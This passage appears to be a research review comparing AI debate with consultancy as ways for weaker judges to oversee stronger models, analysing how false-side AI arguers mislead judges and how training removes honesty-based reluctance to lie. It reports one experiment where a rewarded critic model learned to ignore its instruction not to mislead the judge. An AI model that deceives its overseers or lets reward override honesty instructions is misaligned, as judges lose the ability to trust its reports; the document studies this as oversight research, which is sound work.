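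In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) measured models' beliefs before having them debate. They took 300 questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas, and asked four models each one five times: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. A model's most frequent answer counted as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model's answer changed, which left 145. In the main debates, each model argued both sides of every question against each of the others, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winner.

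All four models won more often when they defended what they believed, both as debaters and as consultants. The gap varied by model. In debates where the speakers took turns, Claude Sonnet 4 was about as persuasive as o3 when both argued for their beliefs, but it finished well behind o3 overall because it did much worse when arguing against its beliefs.

The researchers then gave GPT-5 pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, one for the model's belief and one against it. GPT-5 tended to rate the argument against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. This held for all four models, in both debate and consultancy. If the models had made only a half-hearted effort to argue against their beliefs, or had found nothing to say, those arguments should have looked worse.

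Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may produce more elaborate arguments, as it sometimes does in people, though they doubt this applies to AI. A simpler explanation is that the judge already agreed with the models. In the main debates, Haiku chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of its verdicts, whichever models were arguing. The lowest possible figure is 50%. Many questions also have one side that is much easier to defend. Examples include whether a personal trainer should claim qualifications they don't have and whether a student should look up answers during an online exam. If the four models and the judge all reject cheating, the model arguing for it will usually lose even if it writes the better argument.

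The study is therefore weak support for its conclusion that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. It does suggest that these models were able and willing to argue against their beliefs. When told that they would face a judge with the opposite view, they often chose to defend the side they had rejected earlier, without being assigned it. The evidence on willingness would be stronger with a count of refusals, because the prompts barred debaters from conceding and win rates don't show how often a model tried to concede anyway.

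The result may not carry over to questions of fact. Defending an opinion one doesn't hold is a normal part of debating, and honesty training probably does little to discourage it. Misrepresenting a story to a judge is much closer to what that training is meant to prevent. The concessions on QuALITY and MMLU also came from models released in 2023, and newer models may be more or less likely to defend a wrong answer. Carro and colleagues used newer models, but on questions where no answer was false.

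## Human arguers against GPT-4 arguers

Michael and colleagues had people, and then GPT-4, argue about QuALITY questions in both debate and consultancy. A person who agrees to defend a wrong answer as part of a game has no honesty training to overcome, so the experiment covers skilled as well as weak arguers for the false side. Judges did better in debate than in consultancy when people argued, but not when GPT-4 did.

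### Four conditions

The researchers recruited 19 New York University employees, who took turns as arguers and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team. Six belonged to the research team, and three of those had also debated competitively. The last was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. The researchers kept only questions that careful readers had marked as needing more than a sentence or two of context, so that a debater couldn't easily win with a single quotation.

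The AI arguer was a version of GPT-4 that could take in a whole story at once. Its prompt contained two sample sessions by human arguers and instructions never to concede its answer or reuse a quotation. People judged every session. Between February and August 2023 the group collected 413 sessions:

| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quotation per round (characters) | Average judge score |
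|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 |

The 10-point debate gain with human arguers is statistically significant, though only just (p = 0.04). The 2-point deficit with GPT-4 is not.

Judges look worse by the scores in the last column than by their accuracies. Human debate was the only condition in which the average judge scored above −1, the score for staying at fifty-fifty and stopping immediately. Judges lost points for extra rounds and for overconfidence. A judge who puts 99% on the wrong answer loses 6.6 points in a single session.

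### Why judges did well against GPT-4's lies

Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time, so d was 60%. If half of the consultants were honest, the 74% average implies that h was about 88%. With GPT-4 as the consultant, d was 87% and h was 74%. Replacing people with GPT-4 made judges much better at rejecting wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting right ones, and average accuracy rose by 6 points.

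These percentages come from small samples. A rough calculation, which treats the sessions as independent and assumes that half of the consultants in each condition were honest, gives the 27-point difference in d between people and GPT-4 a margin of error of about 18 points either way. That difference is very unlikely to be chance, so it's safe to conclude that GPT-4 was a worse liar than the human consultants. The 13-point difference between GPT-4's own d and h has a similar margin of error and could be chance, so it's less safe to conclude that judges did better when GPT-4 lied than when it was honest.

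The tips from the group's regular feedback sessions on judging suggest what exposed GPT-4 when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges could ask it to summarise the whole story or ask it about the other answer. The advice for human consultancies was that asking for evidence for the other side might not work, because a human liar could say that the story contained none or could appear to cooperate.

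One human consultant did the second of these in a session about the story "The Cool War", in which a Russian spy sells small arms to some Cubans. The right answer was that the spy wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats, but the consultant argued that he wanted them to make trouble for the Americans. When the judge asked for the best evidence on the other side, the consultant mentioned that the Cubans were later arrested with weapons, but called the scapegoat reading a tough sell and left out the passage in which the spy plants the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The judge finished with 60% confidence in the wrong answer. In a human debate on the same question, the honest debater quoted that passage, and the judge finished with 99% confidence in the right answer.

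GPT-4 also debated this question, and its false-side debater quoted evidence of the planted invoice as if it supported its own side. The judge called the exchange circular and ended with only 65% confidence in the right answer. Michael and colleagues chose these transcripts because they were interesting, so they illustrate how arguers behave but not how often they behave that way.

A judge can learn more from a bad lie than from an honest case. Honest consultants seldom produce strong evidence against their own answer, so a judge who sees such evidence can be almost sure that the consultant is lying. When none appears, the judge still has some doubt about whether the consultant is honest.

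This accounts for a difference in confidence, but it can't by itself make accuracy lower with honest consultants, because a judge who sees no giveaway should still lean towards accepting the answer. Judges were wrong about 26% of honest consultants, so they must have mistaken something in those honest cases for a sign of lying.

GPT-4 offered less than half as much new quotation per round as human consultants, and 26% of the material it quoted in consultancies repeated earlier quotations, compared with 2% for people. One tip for judging GPT-4 was to treat a lack of quotations as a sign of dishonesty, which would also count against an honest GPT-4 consultant. In one session, GPT-4 correctly argued that a story never reveals why a murderer is after the main character, which is hard to prove with quotations. The judge put 99% on the wrong answer, complaining that GPT-4 gave evidence only when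 asked and never disproved the alternative.

Other judges relied on GPT-4's honesty. One of them ordered an honest consultant to argue for the opposite answer, and it replied that the story didn't support that answer. The judge accepted this with 99% confidence, adding "if you can lie then its all over". Judges could also miss an obvious giveaway. A false-side consultant argued that a man never leaves his building because he is locked in, but also confirmed that such buildings were isolated because of radiation from a war. The right answer was fear of radiation, but the judge was 80% confident in the consultant's answer.

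Only some judges seem to have been good at recognizing when GPT-4 was arguing for the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences between judges, and found that those differences were much larger in GPT-4 consultancy than in any other condition. The 87% may therefore depend heavily on who the judges were.

The same research group saw people lie badly again when it tried a different task. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which people who couldn't program had to choose between two possible outputs of a short piece of code. Each pilot had ten debates and ten consultancies. Judges were right in 80% of the debates in both pilots, and in 100% of the consultancies in the first pilot and 90% in the second. In the second pilot, judges gave the right answer an average probability of 87.5% when the consultant was lying and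 65.6% when the consultant was honest. The first pilot showed no such pattern, with averages of 80% for lying consultants and 84% for honest ones.

The first pilot used GPT-4 Turbo as the arguer. One piece of code counted the sentences that begin with the word "I", and a consultant had to claim that it would find one in "Hello world". The consultant defended this as an abstract, metaphorical reading of the code. The second pilot used Claude 3 Opus, which refused to help if the prompt hinted at misleading anyone and sometimes switched sides on easy questions.

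Ten sessions per protocol are too few to rank debate and consultancy, and the group didn't try to. It treated consultancy partly as a check on the experiment. If false-side consultants rarely fool the judge, the models aren't yet the kind of adviser debate is meant to guard against, and a poor result for debate isn't evidence against it. By that standard, the GPT-4 half of the 2023 experiment, with d at 87%, was also a weak test of debate.

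### Correcting the GPT-4 baseline

It is tempting to repair the GPT-4 comparison by giving consultancy a competent liar on paper. Keep GPT-4's h of 74% and replace its d with the 60% that human liars achieved:

corrected consultancy accuracy = (74 + 60) / 2 = 67%

GPT-4 debate, at 78%, would then lead consultancy by 11 points, about the same lead as debate between people has. It would look as though debate had always been better and GPT-4's clumsy lies had hidden the difference.

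However, this improves the liar in consultancy but not in debate. GPT-4 also defended the wrong answer in every debate behind the 78% accuracy figure, and judges probably got some of those debates right because it argued so badly. A liar who can fool 40% of consultancy judges would presumably fool more than 22% of debate judges too, at least if the honest debater were still GPT-4. Debate's lead disappears if its accuracy falls to 67%.

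The leakage model gives an idea of how easily that could happen. If false-side debaters gave themselves away in a share x of the debates, the error rate against one who never did would be 22% / (1 − x). If x is one-third, the error rate is 33%, and debate and consultancy are both 67% accurate. If x is one-half, debate accuracy is 56%, 11 points below consultancy.

For GPT-4 consultants, a d of 60% becomes 87% in the same model if the leak rate is about two-thirds. Debate's corrected lead would disappear if debaters leaked even half as often as consultants. Debaters probably did leak less often, or judges missed more of their leaks, because a rate of two-thirds would imply that judges were 34% accurate against a competent liar, far worse than guessing. But any debater leak rate between zero and one-half is plausible, so the result could be anything from an 11-point lead for debate to an 11-point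 lead for consultancy.

The correction also holds h at 74%, which may introduce an error in the other direction. Judges who knew that GPT-4 lied badly had some reason to trust a consultant that hadn't made an obvious mistake. With better liars, judges would lose that reason, h might fall, and debate would look better. A direct test would keep GPT-4 on the honest side and have people argue for the wrong answers in both protocols, without telling judges whether an arguer was human or GPT-4. Michael and colleagues didn't run these mixed sessions.

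### What else changed between GPT-4 and people

The accuracies fit the view of Michael and colleagues that more skilled arguers raise accuracy in debate and lower it in consultancy. When people replace GPT-4 as the arguers, debate accuracy rises from 78% to 84% and consultancy accuracy falls from 80% to 74%, but neither change is statistically significant. Debate's advantage over consultancy is 12 points larger with human arguers than with GPT-4, with a margin of error of about 16 points on the same rough assumptions as before. The evidence that people lie better than GPT-4 is considerably stronger than the evidence that this changes which protocol is more accurate.

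Replacing GPT-4 with people also strengthened the honest side. The amount of new quotation per round nearly tripled in debate and grew by a factor of about 2.4 in consultancy. On a five-point scale, judges rated human debaters at 2.5 for engaging with their opponents' arguments and GPT-4 at 1.6. If debate accuracy did rise, the honest debaters' improvement must have helped judges more than the false-side debaters' improvement hurt them. The experiment can't show what would happen if only the false-side arguers improved, which is the situation the corrected baseline is meant to represent.

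GPT-4's weakness may have had as much to do with the prompt as with the model. The researchers say they may not have worked hard enough on the prompt to bring out whatever skill the model had. Debate can also keep its advantage when the arguers are AI. Rahman and colleagues had a later model argue about disputed factual claims before human judges, and found debate ahead of consultancy by 10% overall.

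The comparison between human debate and human consultancy is better matched, because the same pool of people lied in both and had a reason to do it well. However, the group was already running human debates in February, but only developed consultancy in June and added GPT-4 in July, and the participants changed over those months. When the regular feedback sessions began, people were practised at judging human debates but still learning to judge consultancies. That probably lowered consultancy accuracy and so inflated the 10-point gain from debate. The gain is still barely significant (p = 0.0487) after adjusting for differences between judges, but this adjustment doesn't remove the effect of practice.

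The gain doesn't seem to depend on the quirks of these particular judges. Valentine reports that when he and his colleagues had GPT-4 judge the human transcripts, it too was more accurate on debates than on consultancies. It also agreed with the human judges much more often on debates. But GPT-4 judged the same arguments, so any weakness in the human liars affects its results too.

Michael and colleagues suspect that their false-side debaters may have given up too easily or missed strategies strong enough to beat an honest opponent. If so, part of the 84% reflects those debaters' mistakes. Human consultants may also have missed good lies, but their job was easier. A consultant can succeed by leaving a passage out, as in the session about the planted invoice, whereas a false-side debater needs a story that still holds up after the opponent quotes that passage. If more practice would have helped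 the false-side debaters more than the consultants, the 10-point gap overstates debate's advantage against the best liars.

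## Varying the strength of untrained arguers

Replacing GPT-4 with people strengthened the honest and false sides together, and changed much else about how they argued. Khan and colleagues varied strength in smaller steps, by using language models of differing ability and letting some choose from more drafts or critiques than others. Nobody had trained the arguers to win debates. The experiments ran between November 2023 and January 2024, so the strongest arguer, GPT-4-Turbo, is now several generations old.

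### The main comparison

In the main comparison, GPT-4-Turbo argued with best-of-16 sampling in both protocols. The judges were 21 people and, separately, a language model.

| Judge | Accuracy with no arguer | Consultancy | Debate | Debate gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 10 points |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 22 points |

With human judges, debate's lead was statistically significant both when they read finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and when they could question the arguers (p = 0.048).

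The model judge averaged 54% in consultancy, little better than guessing. This means h and d add up to 108%, so the judge accepted right answers only 8 points more often than wrong ones. Concessions by false-side consultants can't have helped it much. If the judge accepted honest consultants' answers more than 56% of the time, which seems likely, then it accepted the false side's answer in more than 24% of all consultancies, which is higher than debate's total error rate of 24%. By the test from the simple model, and assuming equal leak rates, any leakage made debate's 22-point gain look smaller than it was.

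More careful judging didn't help consultancy much either. When Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge each transcript several times and took a majority vote, debate accuracy rose by 4 points and consultancy accuracy fell slightly. Voting removes random errors, so most of the consultancy errors were probably not random. Better judge models also improved debate accuracy considerably but consultancy accuracy very little, probably because even a judge that reasons well can't tell what a consultant has left out.

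The human judges differed widely in how well they saw through false-side consultants, but much less in how well they judged honest consultants and debates. The value of d therefore depends heavily on who is judging. The same seems to have been true when people judged GPT-4 for Michael and colleagues.

### What happened as the arguers got stronger

Khan and colleagues then made consultants more persuasive by raising N, the number of drafts sampled. The false side gained more persuasiveness than the honest side, and judge accuracy fell. The researchers suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending right answers but poor at defending wrong ones, so sampling could improve the false arguments more.

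Part of this fall is arithmetic. Let w be the consultant's win rate, meaning the share of sessions in which the judge accepts its answer, averaged over right and wrong answers. Then:

w = ½[h + (1 − d)]

consultancy accuracy = h + ½ − w

If h, the consultant's win rate when arguing for the correct answer, stays the same, every point added to its overall win rate, w, takes a point off judge accuracy. With h at 90%, a rise in w from 60% to 75% lowers accuracy from 80% to 65%. A consultant that always wins leaves judge accuracy at exactly 50%, and Khan and colleagues add that end point to their data when they fit a line through the results. The informative finding is that the extra persuasiveness mostly helped the false side. Judges were therefore accurate with the weaker consultants partly because those consultants lied badly, which a few more drafts could partly fix.

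Debate showed the opposite trend. The researchers built 20 debaters from four models, using different numbers of drafts and critiques, and entered them in a tournament. GPT-4-Turbo judged their debates on 291 questions. Each debater then argued against a copy of itself (self-play) on 400 other questions. Judge accuracy in self-play was higher for debaters that had done better in the tournament. The same trend appeared with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges.

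Some of this strength was specific to the judge. GPT-4-Turbo both scored the drafts and judged the debates, so sampling picked arguments that this model rated highly. When the researchers used GPT-4-Base to score the drafts instead, accuracy fell and was less closely connected with debating skill. Debaters also wrote simultaneously, so the scoring model compared each draft with a stock line claiming that the opponent was wrong, rather than with the opponent's real argument for that round.

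Extra drafts showed no clear benefit with human judges. Before the main comparison, Khan and colleagues ran seven smaller experiments with these judges, starting with a GPT-4 model that wrote one draft and later moving to GPT-4-Turbo with more drafts and new prompts. Accuracy in debates in which judges asked no questions stayed between 86% and 92%. Each experiment debated a different set of questions, so the results could have hidden a small improvement, but probably not a large one.

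Session length also affects the comparison. Extra rounds improved consultancy but not debate. Model judges did best after one or two rounds of debate, and GPT-3.5-Turbo became much less accurate after the second. With model judges, debate's lead would therefore have been smaller over more than three rounds. The researchers infer that false-side debaters grow more persuasive as a debate goes on. But their scoring model rated the false side's drafts lower in later rounds, so a better explanation may be that honest debaters run out of good quotations.

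### Ratings for the honest side and the false side

Tournament results become easier to compare as Elo ratings, which come from chess. Each player gets a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how often one beats the other. If debaters 1 and 2 have ratings E₁ and E₂, then:

probability that debater 1 wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

Only differences between ratings matter, so Khan and colleagues set the rating of Claude 2.1 with a single draft to zero. GPT-4-Turbo, using the best of 16 drafts, scored 141 across the three judges. They also rated each debater separately for defending the right answer and for defending the wrong one. A given model was more persuasive when it defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for stronger debaters. The choice of model affected persuasiveness more than the number of drafts did.

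In self-play, judge accuracy is the probability that the honest copy beats the false-side copy. Suppose the honest copy's rating is 200 points higher. The formula gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or 76%. If a better model adds 100 points to the false side and 150 to the honest side, the advantage grows to 250 points and accuracy rises to 81%, even though the model has also become better at arguing the false side. Khan and colleagues found this pattern.

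If only the liar gains 100 points, the honest side's advantage shrinks to 100 and accuracy falls to 64%. Self-play can't show this, because the same model argues both sides and any change to it affects both. But if honesty training weakens a model only when it lies, removing that training would strengthen only the liar. So although accuracy rises with stronger debaters, it could still fall sharply against a debater that is no longer reluctant to lie.

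Consultancy accuracy would fall as well, so the change in the debate gain depends on which accuracy falls faster. The strong-debate case from the simple model can illustrate this, with debate accuracy at 84%, h at 88% and d at 60%. Adding 100 Elo points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about 1.78. The illustration assumes that a better liar's odds improve by this factor in both protocols while the honest arguers stay as they are.

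| Points added to the liar's rating | Debate accuracy | Consultancy accuracy | Debate gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.0% | 74.0% | 10.0 points |
| 100 | 74.7% | 66.9% | 7.8 points |
| 200 | 62.4% | 60.1% | 2.3 points |
| 300 | 48.3% | 54.5% | −6.2 points |

A stronger liar could lower accuracy more in debate than in consultancy, because every debate includes a liar but only half of consultancies do. If judges keep trusting honest consultants 88% of the time, a liar who always persuades them would lower consultancy accuracy to 44%, but could lower debate accuracy to zero.

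Assuming equal improvement may be unfair to debate, since selective quotation helps a consultant more than a debater who faces an opponent. Suppose that a change gives a lying consultant 200 points but a lying debater only 100. Consultancy accuracy then falls to 60.1% and debate accuracy only to 74.7%, so the debate gain rises to 14.6 percentage points. Whether debate keeps its advantage against better liars therefore depends on how much an honest opponent offsets their extra skill, which self-play experiments don't measure.

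### Mismatched pairs in the tournament

The tournament included debates between unequal opponents, and Khan and colleagues list the win rates for all 40 matches. Each win rate averages two versions of the match, with the debaters swapping answers between them, so it limits what judge accuracy could be when the stronger debater argues for the false answer but doesn't give that accuracy directly.

Let a be the weaker debater's win rate when it defends the right answer, and b its win rate when it defends the wrong one. The listed figure is (a + b)/2. The judge's accuracy when the stronger debater defends the wrong answer is a, and since b can't be negative, a can't exceed twice the listed figure. The table applies this bound to four matches, all with GPT-4-Turbo as judge.

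| Weaker debater | Stronger debater | Weaker debater's win rate | Highest possible accuracy when the stronger one lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-8 | GPT-4-Turbo, best-of-32 | 18.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, one draft | Claude 2.1, one draft improved with critiques | 13.5% | 27.0% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, one draft | GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-16 | 22.6% | 45.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, best-of-16 | Claude 2.1, best-of-4 with critiques | 27.5% | 55.0% |

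In the first three matches, the judge's verdict depended more on which debater was stronger than on which answer was right, so its accuracy was below chance when the stronger debater argued for the wrong answer. In the first match, assuming that having the right answer did not put a debater at a disadvantage, accuracy was between 18% and 36% when GPT-4-Turbo argued for the wrong answer and at least 82% when it argued for the right one.

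The third match comes closest to strengthening a false-side debater without changing the model. Both debaters were GPT-3.5-Turbo, but one chose from sixteen drafts and the other had only one. The debater with more drafts won at least 55% of the time when it defended the wrong answer. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo with one draft finished last of the 20 debaters, so its arguments may often have been barely usable. If so, the extra drafts helped mostly by letting the debater discard failures, which a better model would produce less often.

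Weaker judges were less sensitive to the mismatch. In the first match, GPT-3.5-Turbo won 25.3% of the time when Claude 2.1 judged the same transcripts and 30.4% when another GPT-3.5-Turbo did. The corresponding upper limits on the chance of catching the stronger liar are about 51% and 61%, so that chance could have been slightly better than even.

These matches show that debate needs an honest side of roughly comparable strength, but not that consultancy would do better, because a debater strong enough to beat an honest opponent might fool a consultancy judge even more often. Khan and colleagues had to separate the wins by side to calculate their honest and false ratings, so the same data could give exact accuracies for mismatched debates. A fair comparison would also need to test the stronger model as a false-side consultant and the weaker one as an honest consultant on the same questions.

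### Weak arguers and human judges

In January 2024, Khan and colleagues tested two weaker arguers with human judges, Claude 2.1 with best-of-4 (rated 79) and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 (rated −60). They collected 519 judgments on 32 questions. Both models were less persuasive consultants than GPT-4-Turbo, and the gap between h and d narrowed. Debate accuracy was also lower than in any experiment with GPT-4 models.

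Debate accuracy fell with the weaker models, so judges must have lost more from the weaker case for the right answer than they gained from the weaker case for the wrong one. GPT-3.5-Turbo argued less well for either answer. A model that strong honesty training has made reluctant to lie may instead argue very well for the right answer and badly only for the wrong one.

The consultancy results are harder to interpret because, when no person asked questions live, a copy of the consultant did the questioning. Replacing GPT-4-Turbo with GPT-3.5-Turbo therefore weakened both the consultant and its questioner. A weaker questioner would expose fewer lies, which would hide some of the improvement in d that a clumsier liar should bring.

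The Elo ratings also poorly predicted how human judges would perform. Human judges did about equally well with the two weaker arguers, which were 139 points apart, but responded quite differently to GPT-4-Turbo, which was only 62 points above Claude 2.1. Khan and colleagues conclude that people and language models differ in what persuades them. Two false-side arguers with the same Elo rating may therefore mislead a model judge equally often but a human judge at different rates.

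### Beyond the reading test

All of these results come from QuALITY stories. Kenton and colleagues tested whether they hold elsewhere, using 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued in both protocols, and the judges were four models ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5. In three tasks, a text was hidden from the judge. Five other tasks used text with nothing hidden, and one combined text with images.

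Debate was more accurate than consultancy on all three task types. Kenton and colleagues contradict themselves on whether the difference for image questions is statistically significant, so the evidence is firmer for the two text-based types.

Debate compares less well with a judge working alone. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, debate gave GPT-3.5 a small advantage over answering unaided (p = 0.037), gave Gemini Pro 1.0 no significant advantage, and made Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate. Consultancy did worse than debate, and on the image questions it also did worse than letting the judge answer alone. Debate's lead over consultancy on these tasks may therefore come more from consultants misleading the judge than from debate helping it.

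This suggests that the false-side consultants were at least somewhat persuasive. If the judge had usually been able to tell that they were lying, listening to them should have made it more accurate than it was without help. With Gemini Pro 1.5 as judge, they lowered accuracy by more than the honest consultants raised it. Reluctance may still have weakened them, but they were persuasive enough to make consultancy a bad source of advice.

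Kenton and colleagues consider consultancy a weak baseline. They say stronger evidence for debate would be a significant lead over the unaided judge, or accuracy as high as that of a judge who can read the hidden text. On tasks with a hidden text, debate beat the unaided judge, except when Gemma 7B was the judge, but it didn't match a judge who could read the text. On the other tasks, debate's lead over the unaided judge was small at best.

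They also found much weaker effects of arguer strength. Best-of-4 sampling seemed to raise a debater's rating without significantly changing judge accuracy, which they call a mildly negative sign, since best-of-N is meant to imitate the effect of training. But their method may have selected less strongly for persuasiveness than the one used by Khan and colleagues, because Gemini Pro 1.5 picked the most persuasive of only four drafts, even when a different model was judging. Reducing both protocols from three rounds to one also made no significant difference, so consultancy's benefit from longer questioning on QuALITY may not be general.

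To calculate ratings, Kenton and colleagues paired five debaters in 512 short debates judged by Gemini Pro 1.5. Every debater was more persuasive when arguing for the right answer. On tasks with a text hidden from the judge, accuracy rose and the honest advantage grew slightly as debaters got stronger. On the other text tasks, neither showed a clear upward trend. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge who can see all the material relies less on the debaters, so their skill matters less.

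These debates consisted only of opening statements, so the honest side could not answer the false side. A stronger honest debater is supposed to gain its advantage in rebuttal, so leaving rebuttals out could have flattened the trend. The judge may also have distorted the ratings. Gemini models rated GPT-3.5 lower than its general ability would suggest, perhaps because they prefer text from their own family.

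Even so, the difference between tasks affects what to expect from better liars. On QuALITY, strengthening the model that argued both sides helped the honest side more, which could partly offset improved lying. On tasks where the honest side's advantage doesn't grow, that offset is missing, and anything that improves only the false side will lower debate accuracy. The growth on QuALITY may also depend on the quotation check, which favours the honest side.

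Changing one side's strength alone is difficult with language models, because ability and honesty training are mixed together in the same model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei's 2018 proposal included a simpler game that avoids this problem. Two players argued about what an image showed by revealing a few of its pixels to a judge that couldn't see the rest. The players were search algorithms, so they had no honesty training and no reluctance to mislead, and an experimenter could set how hard each one searched. The original experiment compared debate with showing random pixels, not with consultancy. Adding a consultant that searches as hard as the lying debater would put equally willing liars in both protocols, though pixels leave out most of what makes a spoken lie persuasive.

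## Arguers trained to persuade

Training can remove a language model's reluctance to mislead because, unlike best-of-N sampling, it changes the drafts the model writes. If a model is rewarded only when the judge sides with it, conceding lowers its reward, so concessions should become rare whatever their cause. If debate still outperforms consultancy after this training, less of its advantage is due to reluctance.

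Kenton and colleagues saw this happen in their 2026 experiment with mathematics problems. One copy of a model wrote a solution, and a second copy, the critic, earned reward when a weaker judge rejected it. The usual prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and not to mislead the judge. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, so the reward overrode the instruction to be honest. The critic behaved the same way when the prompt instead told it never to suggest that a solution was right.

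### Training debaters and consultants

Arnesen and colleagues ran the main experiment that trained arguers for both debate and consultancy. They used QuALITY, with the best distractor as the wrong answer, and trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, in two stages.

In the first stage, the model imitated about 2,500 speeches per protocol, taken from the human arguers of Michael and colleagues and the GPT-4-Turbo arguers of Khan and colleagues. About half of the debate speeches defended wrong answers, so the model saw examples of committed lying before it received any reward.

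The second stage used a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of outputs. The model wrote two versions of its first speech and two continuations of each, which made four transcripts. The judge gave each transcript a probability that the arguer's answer was right. A second speech's score C was that probability, and a first speech's score was the average over its two continuations. The model then learned to prefer the better speech of each pair with a target probability of:

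P(speech 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(C₁ − C₂)))

The constant γ was 7 for debaters and 10 for consultants. If two debate speeches score 0.7 and 0.4, the target is 89%. Both speeches in a pair defend the same answer, so when only one contains a concession, the model learns to avoid conceding. The researchers did this for both answers to 1,252 questions, in two rounds, without using the answer key.

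The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts from the earlier experiments. Without that training, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although half of them were wrong. In consultancy, it was also prompted to reject an answer if a consultant defending the truth would have had stronger arguments. A weak case could therefore count against a consultant even if it contained no concession. The judge asked no questions, so consultants couldn't give anything away under questioning.

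### Accuracy before and after training

Training made both kinds of arguer more persuasive. The debater's win rate against other saved versions of itself rose from 31% after imitation training to 67% after DPO. In debate, judge accuracy on 433 test questions rose by 4 points (p < 10⁻⁶). The judge sided with the consultant 36% of the time before DPO and 50% afterwards, but was no more accurate. Averaged over all the saved versions, judge accuracy was 77% in debate and 68% in consultancy.

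Arnesen and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for consultants arguing the true and false sides, but their figures allow an estimate. If A is consultancy accuracy and w is the consultant's win rate, the earlier formulas give h = A + w − ½ and d = A − w + ½. Consultancy accuracy showed no trend, so the table uses 68% for both rows.

| Consultant | Win rate (w) | Accuracy with honest consultant (h) | Accuracy with false-side consultant (d) |
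|---|---|---|---|
| After imitation only | 36% | 54% | 82% |
| After DPO | 50% | 68% | 68% |

False-side consultants went from fooling the judge 18% of the time to 32%, but this didn't show in the average, which stayed the same. Better lying may not explain all of the rise, because honest consultants also gained 14 points. The researchers suspect that the judge was sceptical of the early model because the judge had learned from people and GPT-4-Turbo, who argued differently or better. Some of the rise may therefore have happened because the judge became less suspicious of the model in general.

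By these estimates, the judge was wrong in 23% of debates, and false-side consultants fooled it in 16% of all consultancies. By the simple model's test, any remaining leaks would therefore have inflated the debate gain if they were equally common in both protocols, which is the opposite of the result for Khan and colleagues' human judges. The inflation is probably small: if a fifth of false-side arguers still leaked in each protocol, the gain without leaks would be about 7 points instead of 9. The gain would reach zero only if 56% leaked, and debate accuracy without leaks would then be below 50%.

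Unequal leak rates are a bigger threat. If 28% of false-side debaters leaked and no consultants did, the whole gain would be an artefact. This remains possible because Arnesen and colleagues report win rates but not counts of concessions. However, DPO penalised concessions in both protocols.

Another of their results makes reluctance an unlikely explanation. Before the debater's DPO training, they asked it which answer it would rather defend. It chose the right one on 66% of the questions, which they labeled easy, and they labeled the rest hard. On hard questions, the false-side arguer was defending the answer the model preferred, so it had little reason to argue weakly.

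| Protocol | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |
| Double consultancy | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Single consultancy | 73.5% | 56.7% |

Debate led ordinary (single) consultancy by 9.0 points on both sets. If this lead had depended on models arguing badly for answers they rejected, it should have been smaller on the hard set. But a model's choice of side only roughly indicates what it believes, particularly if the model was trained to argue rather than to answer questions.

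### Letting the judge hear both cases

Unlike debate, single consultancy has neither an opponent nor a case for the other answer. Arnesen and colleagues used the other forms of consultancy in the table to separate the effects of these two differences.

Ensembled consultancy combines two separate consultancies on the same question, one for each answer. Let t be the judge's probability for the right answer after hearing the honest consultant, and let f be the judge's probability for the wrong answer after hearing the false-side consultant. The combined probability for the right answer is the average of t and 1 − f, which is above 50% exactly when t is greater than f.

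Suppose the judge distrusts everyone, so that t is 45% and f is 20%. In single consultancy the judge rejects both the honest consultant and the liar, so its accuracy is 50%. The ensembled verdict is correct because the honest case was more convincing than the false one. General suspicion or gullibility shifts t and f together, so it largely cancels out.

In double consultancy, the judge sees both sets of speeches at once, but the consultants don't see each other's arguments and so can't answer them.

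| Baseline | What the judge evaluates | Accuracy | Debate gain over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One case | 68% | 9 points |
| Ensembled consultancy | Both cases, separately | 72% | 5 points |
| Double consultancy | Both cases, together | 75% | 2 points |

The judge gained four points from having a case for each answer and three more from reading the two cases side by side, so about seven of debate's nine points came without any exchange between the arguers.

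These two baselines also handle a weak false side more fairly. Each includes a false-side arguer on every question, as debate does, which removes the factor of one half from the simple model. Let q again be the judge's leak-free accuracy in debate, and k the same for double consultancy. If a share L of false-side arguers leak in both and the judge catches every leak, then:

debate gain over double consultancy = [L + (1 − L)q] − [L + (1 − L)k] = (1 − L)(q − k)

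Leakage can shrink this gain but can't create one or reverse its sign. If a fifth of false-side arguers leaked, for example, a true gain of 2.5 points would be measured as 2. The same holds for ensembled consultancy if a leak pulls f below t, but it doesn't hold for single consultancy, as the simple model showed.

### What rebuttal adds

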